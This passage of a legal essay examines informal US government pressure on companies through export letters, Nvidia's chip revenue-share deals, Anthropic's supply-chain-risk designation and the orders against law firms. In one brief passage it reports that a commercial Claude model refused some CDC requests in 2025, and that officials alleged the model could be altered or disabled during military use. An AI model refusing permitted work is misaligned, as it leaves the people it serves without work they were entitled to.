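An export can also happen inside the United States. If a California chip company shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, it makes a "deemed export" to China, because the rules treat a release of technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. Not all exposure to technology counts as a release, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to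 Fable an Export?* BIS said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of software that computers run.

### The is-informed letter

BIS has to publish a rule to change the list, but it can restrict a single company by sending an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named item. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once. Officials may also give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

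BIS can have good reason to act quickly and in secret. If it learns that a shipment is heading for a weapons laboratory, a public proposal would prompt the buyer to hurry. The Biden administration used letters in August 2022 to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and published a general rule in October. But officials can withdraw a letter as quickly as they sent it, which makes it easy to offer as a concession in negotiations. In May 2025 BIS restricted sales to China by the main producers of chip-design software, then lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a trade truce with Beijing. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 2026 letter that led the AI developer Anthropic to disable two models worldwide.

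A company that receives a letter may not know whether its competitors have received one too, which makes unequal treatment hard to detect.

### What Congress exempted from review

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the ordinary rules for how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The 2018 Act exempts "the functions exercised under" it from nearly all of these rules, according to the U.S. Code. That wording covers general regulations, decisions on individual licences and is-informed letters.

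| Ordinary protection | Section of title 5, U.S. Code | Under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a rule and a chance to comment | 553 | Does not apply |
| A trial-like hearing, if a statute calls for one | 554, 556, 557 | Applies only to penalties |
| Prompt notice of a refusal, with reasons | 555 | Does not apply, but the Act has its own duty to explain refusals |
| A warning before an agency withdraws a licence | 558 | Does not apply |
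| Court review of arbitrary or unsupported decisions | 701–706 | Does not apply |

The exclusions do not cover the Freedom of Information Act (section 552), but a separate provision keeps licence applications confidential. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or did something the 2018 Act plainly forbids. The second kind of claim is hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Commerce Department's blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the department had not clearly exceeded its powers.

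The previous export law had the same exemption, but it also stated Congress's intent that officials should, where practicable, propose new controls for public comment first, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The 2018 Act instead requires the president to notify two congressional committees before changing the regulations. An is-informed letter does not change the regulations, so it probably does not require even this notice.

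Officials can restrict a whole industry within days. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 15 November 2026 a rule that it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for many shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

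### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, with performance just below the limits that BIS had set in 2023. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The order left Nvidia with stock it could not sell and supplies it had promised to buy, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million for its similar chip, the MI308.

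Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It issued the licences only in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated that down to 15%. He also called the H20 obsolete, which, if true, would have made the security risk small.

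Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that the administration had expected the company to pay 15% of its H20 sales, but that it had paid nothing on the relatively small number of chips it shipped, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Teter had told officials that Nvidia would not pay because he saw no legal basis for the payment, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026).

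Nvidia's refusal cost it little. Beijing had discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20, and Nvidia's sales of the chip in the autumn quarter of 2025 came to only about $50 million, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, by contrast, said publicly in December 2025 that her company was prepared to pay.

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

By then Nvidia wanted to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip that American rules had kept out of the country. In October 2025, while the president was considering the decision, someone from the White House asked Nvidia for $25 million towards Trump's new ballroom. Nvidia gave the money and asked not to be named, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), which draws on Huang's sworn testimony. Trump approved H200 sales two months later. The timing does not prove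 that the donation secured the approval, since other large companies also gave to the ballroom and Huang had been arguing for access to China for years. Even so, with billions of dollars at stake, Nvidia could hardly treat the request as an ordinary appeal for donations.

Huang and Teter met Trump at the White House on 3 December. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Trump wanted 50% of the proceeds, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%, which Huang accepted. Teter gave a slightly different account, recalling that Trump considered figures from 5% to 25% and that Huang warned 25% would make the sales unviable.

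Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review H200 export applications case by case, and Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 (Evans 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H200, so the government could collect the tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

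Nvidia also helped to write the licence terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Teter to work on them, and Teter sent drafts to ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers and passed their edits back to Washington. The buyers were therefore commenting on safeguards meant to constrain them, though regulators do often ask an industry which rules are workable. Kessler also pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

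BIS eventually approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies. But deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and in early November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, those chips would have earned the Treasury about $600 million. In mid-November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped the shipments and planned no more.

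### Is the government's share legal?

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court applies this ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue also rises with value, and Nvidia would have received only permission to sell in return.

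The 2018 Act is a second obstacle because it bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a licence. The companies needed the licences and received them only after agreeing to pay. It would therefore be a strain for officials to argue that the 15% was a charge on later sales, unrelated to handling the application, or that it was a voluntary agreement rather than a tax.

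The administration said little about the law when it announced the 15% share. The White House press secretary said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics, and the department never published a rule requiring payment. Officials mostly defended the arrangement as good business for taxpayers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested it could be a model for other industries.

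A court would probably find the tariff on the H200 easier to uphold than the 15% share, which had no published legal basis. The tariff taxes an import, and Congress has long let presidents set tariffs for reasons of national security. The January licensing rule also required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, which gave them another reason to pass through the country. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the tariff a workaround, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (Shilov, 2026) quotes him as saying of the administration and Nvidia, "They were trying to do something illegal". His objection has some force, because the tariff exempts chips for American data centres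 and so falls largely on chips bound for other countries.

### Payment without punishment for speech

Officials wanted money from Nvidia and support for their industrial policy. In April 2025, for example, the company promised to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States, and the White House claimed credit. There is little sign that anyone punished Nvidia for what it said. Huang publicly called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, and the administration loosened them within two months. Unlike ABC, Nvidia has no obvious claim of retaliation for speech.

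The two chips also gave the government different kinds of leverage. Officials took away Nvidia's existing H20 business and then sold it back, much as McChesney's theory of rent extraction would predict, whereas with the H200 they offered access that the rules had previously denied. Huang told the committees that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us", and a company that sees access as a gift has little ground to complain about its price.

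If a chip would help China's military, it will do so whether or not the Treasury receives 25%, so the payment does not reduce the danger that justifies the licence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected to the 15% deal on these grounds, saying "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". An administration that already considers the risk acceptable can reply that taxpayers might as well benefit. But if the government earns money from every approval, officials have a reason to judge the risk acceptable.

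### Why exporters seldom sue

Nvidia did not go to court over the 15% share, although its own lawyer thought it had no legal basis. A judge could have struck down the payment but would almost certainly not have ordered the Commerce Department to grant the licences. Officials could then have refused them on security grounds, which judges are reluctant to overrule. A lawsuit can also outlast the commercial life of a chip. Outsiders sometimes sue instead, as the company Legion Legaltech did over the letter to Anthropic. But federal courts require plaintiffs to show that they were harmed directly, which would be difficult for a rival or a member of Congress who does not have to make Nvidia's payment.

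Nvidia would also need new permission to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, and Huang said it would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of those sales too. He puts the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that the company's lobbying cost $10 million and that Teter spoke to officials several times a day. Suing would have put that access at risk. The government's demands may also grow, since Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia.

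Withholding the H20 payment cost Nvidia less than suing would have, and it left the government to find a legal basis for its demand. This worked only because the demand was informal. An importer that refuses to pay a formal charge such as a tariff cannot expect customs officers to release its goods.

Congress has examined these arrangements more closely than any court. Senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees opened an investigation in November 2026, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Two Republican-led House committees questioned Huang and Teter under oath in early December. The transcripts, starting with Huang's in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), made public their testimony about the 50% demand and the unpaid 15%, a year or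 more after the events. Huang said repeatedly that he could not recall key details of his dealings with the administration.

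## Government contracts and blacklists

Export officials control what a company may sell abroad, and procurement officials control what it may sell to the American government, which spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts. No supplier has a right to that business, and many could survive without it, but officials can exclude a supplier in a way that also drives off its private customers. The Trump administration did this to the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 and had tried it on several law firms a year earlier. The administration describes its action against Anthropic as a matter of military security and its actions against the law firms as a response to their misconduct.

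### How agencies pick and drop suppliers

An agency usually invites bids and scores them on published criteria such as price and technical quality. Losing bidders can protest to the GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The agency can later end a contract "for convenience", without alleging fault. It then pays for the work done and the cost of winding down, but not the supplier's expected profits, so cancelling is fairly cheap.

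Debarment shuts a company out of new contracts with every federal agency, usually for up to three years. The grounds include fraud and serious failures on past contracts. Officials must give the company their reasons and a chance to reply before debarring it. Other contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason, though they can still buy its off-the-shelf commercial products.

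A supply chain risk designation bars a supplier from US defence work as a security danger and can make other contractors drop it. Congress created this power in the defence act for 2011 because it feared that adversaries would hide malicious code in military equipment. The defence secretary can skip the hearing that debarment requires, since a warning would help a real saboteur. But the exclusion covers only sensitive national security systems, and it gives the secretary no power over other agencies or over what military contractors buy for their other work.

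In practice, the label still affects business outside military work. An engineering company that uses one AI model for military and civilian projects would have to keep the two apart and be able to prove it. Dropping the model may be easier, whether or not the company believes the accusation. Suppose an AI developer sells $100 million a year to the Pentagon and $3 billion to companies that also hold Pentagon contracts. Losing a tenth of the second sum would cost it $300 million, three times the loss of its direct Pentagon sales. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

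### Amazon and the JEDI contract

Amazon made the best-known earlier allegation of political interference in a contract. In 2019 the Pentagon was choosing one company for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Amazon was the favourite. President Trump often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who owned the *Washington Post*. In July Trump said he would look into the contract because competitors had complained, and in October the Pentagon chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had pressed officials to deny it the contract.

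In February 2020 a judge halted the work because the Pentagon had probably made a technical mistake in assessing Microsoft's bid. She did not decide whether Trump had interfered. Two months later the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the officials who picked Microsoft had felt no pressure from the White House. But the White House had restricted what witnesses could say about their dealings with it, so the inspector general could not rule out interference higher up.

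The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, under President Biden, saying that its needs had changed. In December 2022 it split a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. No court ruled on Amazon's accusation of political interference. Scoring a large bid involves so many technical judgments that a losing bidder can rarely show that politics decided the result.

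### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic's case left a much fuller record because the president and the defence secretary announced their decision on social media. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Biden nominee, reviewed that record in her ruling of 27 August, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Most of the facts in it are undisputed.

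American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block prohibited uses.

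In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons controlled without people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

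Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the military. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

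### The events from 27 February

About an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this meant that a military supplier could not use Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts, such as general accounting.

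Agencies obeyed within days. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a small fraction of that loss would exceed what the Pentagon was paying the company.

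Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation in a post before the paperwork was done. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, finished a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, the first business day after the post. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

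Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on both section 3252, the provision from the defence act, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress reserved challenges under the 2018 act for the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March, in the California case, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

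### The August ruling

Lin made the suspension permanent in August, after finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The most direct evidence was Michael's memorandum, in which he attributed the company's rising "risk level" partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and that nobody had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

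She also did not believe that officials feared sabotage. They had considered declaring Claude essential in February and pursued a contract in March, and from April the government discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. Officials also changed their account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. A week later Michael dropped the claim and wrote instead that a future version might contain hidden changes, although the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it.

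Lin found that due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The company could have corrected the mistake about remote access in a single letter.

The designation also failed under section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin took to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement over terms. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure would work, but there was no record that he or anyone else had considered one. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

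Lin ruled against Anthropic on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. Her ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude. When she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to silence criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, he would not answer yes or no.

### The government's case and the second designation

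The government says the dispute was about control of the military. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued in April that the armed forces need full access to any model built into sensitive systems, and that command belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argued that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The Pentagon also told Lin that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

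The Pentagon could point to two incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. After the American operation that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might stop its software from working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

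The Pentagon maintained that its label still applied after Lin's rulings. It was legally right, because she had no power over the designation under the 2018 Act, which the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend on 8 April. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

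On 25 September the same court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relies heavily on the broader wording of the 2018 Act.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
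| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force; rehearing request pending |

Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, read "manipulate" as to arrange or control skilfully. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains it to refuse certain tasks, and the judges found that its good intentions made no difference. They also found that it didn't matter that Anthropic cannot access installed models, because the Pentagon will need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

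Judge Karen Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented. She noted that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious code, and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because on the majority's reading almost any software company that builds limits into its product and enforces its licence could qualify as a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon would hardly need debarment. The majority can reply that the secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, but judges defer heavily to him on that question.

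The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's response and upheld its decision on 3 June. The judges held that any earlier error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its arguments and lost. This gives officials little reason to hear from a company before excluding it, since they can invite its objections afterwards and reject them.

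The two courts disagree most about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon kept giving it work. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the talks continued. Hegseth acted only when Amodei refused the contract term.

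There is a strong argument that Anthropic was punished for refusing the contract terms rather than for its public criticism. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract and threatened it two days before Amodei's public refusal, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the label by signing. But the severity of the punishment supports Lin's view that the criticism mattered. A dispute over military terms does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to give up Claude, or why military contractors had to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic. Perhaps the refusal led to the exclusion, and the public criticism led officials to go much further. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, and said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252.

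Hegseth celebrated on X by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in Pentagon work, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies.

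### The orders against law firms

Trump had used clients in much the same way in his 2025 orders against five law firms. Each firm had employed or represented people he considered enemies. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, WilmerHale had employed the special counsel Robert Mueller, and Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company that sued over false claims about the 2020 election. Jenner & Block and Paul Weiss had each employed a lawyer who investigated Trump. The White House accused the firms of abusing the legal system for political ends and of discriminating by race in hiring.

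The orders told agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and avoid hiring them. They also required government contractors to disclose any business with the firm, and told agencies to end, where the law allowed, contracts on which the firm had worked. The threat to clients' contracts was the most dangerous part. Perkins Coie's fifteen largest clients, which brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue, all held or sought government contracts.

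Paul Weiss settled within a week, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight other firms made agreements without being named in an order. Some of them had received letters from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission questioning their diversity programmes.

| Firm | Named in an order? | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | Yes | $40 million |
| Skadden, Milbank, Willkie Farr, Cadwalader | No | $100 million each |
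| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | No | $125 million each |
| **Total** | | **$940 million** |

The work was to go to causes that both the firms and the administration supported, such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism. The promised amounts rose quickly after the first deal. Firms that Trump had not targeted promised at least two and a half times as much as the one that he had targeted.

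The other four firms sued. Judges suspended the main parts of each order within a week of its signing, and in May and June 2025 four different judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, struck the orders down as unconstitutional. They included Richard Leon, who had presided over the AT&T trial, and Loren AliKhan, who later ruled for ABC. The Justice Department appealed. It asked to drop the appeals on 2 March 2026, but decided the next day to continue them.

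### Settling and fighting compared

Paul Weiss had reasons to settle. The $40 million in free legal work it promised was about 1.5% of one year's revenue, spread over several years, and large firms do a lot of free work anyway. The chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. He thought winning in court would not help, because clients would still see Paul Weiss as unwelcome in Washington.

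But the firms that sued did not collapse, and settling had drawbacks beyond the free work. Several leading litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher to Jenner & Block, *The New York Times* reported. Trump also soon suggested that the settling firms could help with his trade negotiations, which had little to do with helping veterans, and by August 2025 Paul Weiss and Kirkland were reportedly working for the Commerce Department.

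The firms that sued and the firms that settled are hard to compare because their businesses differ. Three of the four that sued are known mainly for litigation, and a public fight with the government may attract clients to them. Most of the firms that settled earn far more from mergers and other corporate deals, for which their clients need federal approval. They may have judged their own position correctly.

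Anthropic has had more mixed results than the law firms. It kept its restrictions, and Lin stopped the measures that threatened most of its revenue. In its defence, the government cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, which Lin gave little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. But Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work, and in June it faced a separate government restriction on exporting its models. National security explains part of the difference. Judges treated the law firm orders as plain punishment, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that the military had a real worry about relying on Claude.

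OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Henderson wrote in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues more broadly in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has turned a defence against foreign spying into a potential means of coercion in federal purchasing. A supplier can still ask for limits on how the military uses its product, but it now has to consider how refusing to drop them might affect the rest of its business.

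## What courts can and cannot stop

ABC, Anthropic and the law firms all relied mainly on the First Amendment, which can make an official act unlawful even if a statute permits it. Judges have developed separate tests for officials who threaten speakers, punish them, attach conditions to a benefit, or require permission to speak. Plaintiffs have used these tests against officials of both parties. The tests work best when the official has left a record and the plaintiff can wait for a ruling.

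### Threats made through a third party

The law on jawboning starts with *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission could not ban books, but it sent a distributor lists of titles it found "objectionable" and pointed out that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police. The distributor withdrew the books, and an officer visited to check what it had done. The commission said it had only been giving advice, but the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats.

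In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), Justice Sotomayor applied the same rule for a unanimous court. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator under Governor Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat. In 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. The policy had legal defects because it covered intentional crimes and the NRA was promoting it without a licence.

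After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she offered to overlook breaches unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Other organisations, including the state bar association, offered similar policies. In April she wrote to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA and the "reputational risks" involved. Lockton, which administered the NRA's policies, had already told the NRA privately that it would stop working with it to avoid losing its New York licence. Lockton, Lloyd's and the insurer Chubb agreed to settlements with fines totalling $13.3 million. Lockton and Chubb also promised not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance, even if it was lawful.

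Sotomayor wrote that Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and pursue the breaches, but not to threaten enforcement to suppress the group's advocacy. An official's words are coercive if a reasonable recipient would take them as a threat of government action aimed at someone's speech. Lower courts consider the official's tone and regulatory authority, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurrence summarised by SCOTUSblog, called these factors mere "guideposts". A calmly worded letter can therefore be coercive if its author controls the recipient's licence.

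The NRA still lost, and no trial ever tested its account, which the justices had to assume was true. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The court agreed that officials clearly may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech, but it found no earlier case that clearly applied this rule to pressure on insurers, whose business is not itself expressive. In its last appeal, the NRA (2026) objected that the same reasoning would give immunity to an anti-abortion governor who coerced an abortion-rights group's insurers. The objection is persuasive, though an official who copied Vullo today would find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

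The American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA in the Supreme Court despite disagreeing with it about guns. Courts have since cited the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the case when considering cases about speakers across the political spectrum, according to the Bloomberg Government opinion article *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*.

A month after *Vullo*, a similar complaint against the Biden administration failed in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the direct personal harm required to bring a case in federal court. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure,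 so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought at least one plaintiff had shown that connection and called the officials' conduct coercion. Few targets of informal pressure will be able to point, as the NRA did in *Vullo*, to a specific regulator, meeting and alleged bargain.

### Proving retaliation

Coercion comes before the speech or conduct an official wants to control, and retaliation comes after it. A firm that alleges First Amendment retaliation must prove that its speech was protected, that an official did something that would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech caused the official to do it, which officials rarely admit.

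The usual method of proof comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a dispute over a teacher's job. Fred Doyle had told a radio station about his school's new dress code for staff and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both when it declined to renew his contract. The Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that his speech was a motivating factor in the decision. If he did, the board had to prove that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Doyle eventually lost on that point.

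A regulated firm's clean record therefore matters as much as the official's hostility. If a station has seriously broken the rules, the FCC can win by proving that it would have acted against any station with that record, even if the FCC's chairman detested the station's news programmes. Plaintiffs answer with evidence about timing, departures from normal practice and gentler treatment of comparable firms. In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had made its initial showing and that the government had failed to rebut it.

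Criminal charges are harder to challenge. William Moore ran a company that made scanners for sorting mail, and he lobbied against the technology the Postal Service preferred. Postal inspectors investigated him and pushed for his prosecution, but a judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) the Supreme Court held that anyone who sues over a retaliatory prosecution must prove that the charges lacked probable cause. This is difficult to prove because probable cause requires much less evidence than a conviction.

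### Contractors who criticise their customer

Until 1996 it was unclear whether a government supplier had any protection for its speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and publicly criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The city of Northlake, Illinois, stopped calling O'Hare Truck Service to tow cars after its owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and backed his opponent. The Supreme Court ruled for both businesses on the same day, by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that American politicians had always favoured their supporters when awarding contracts.

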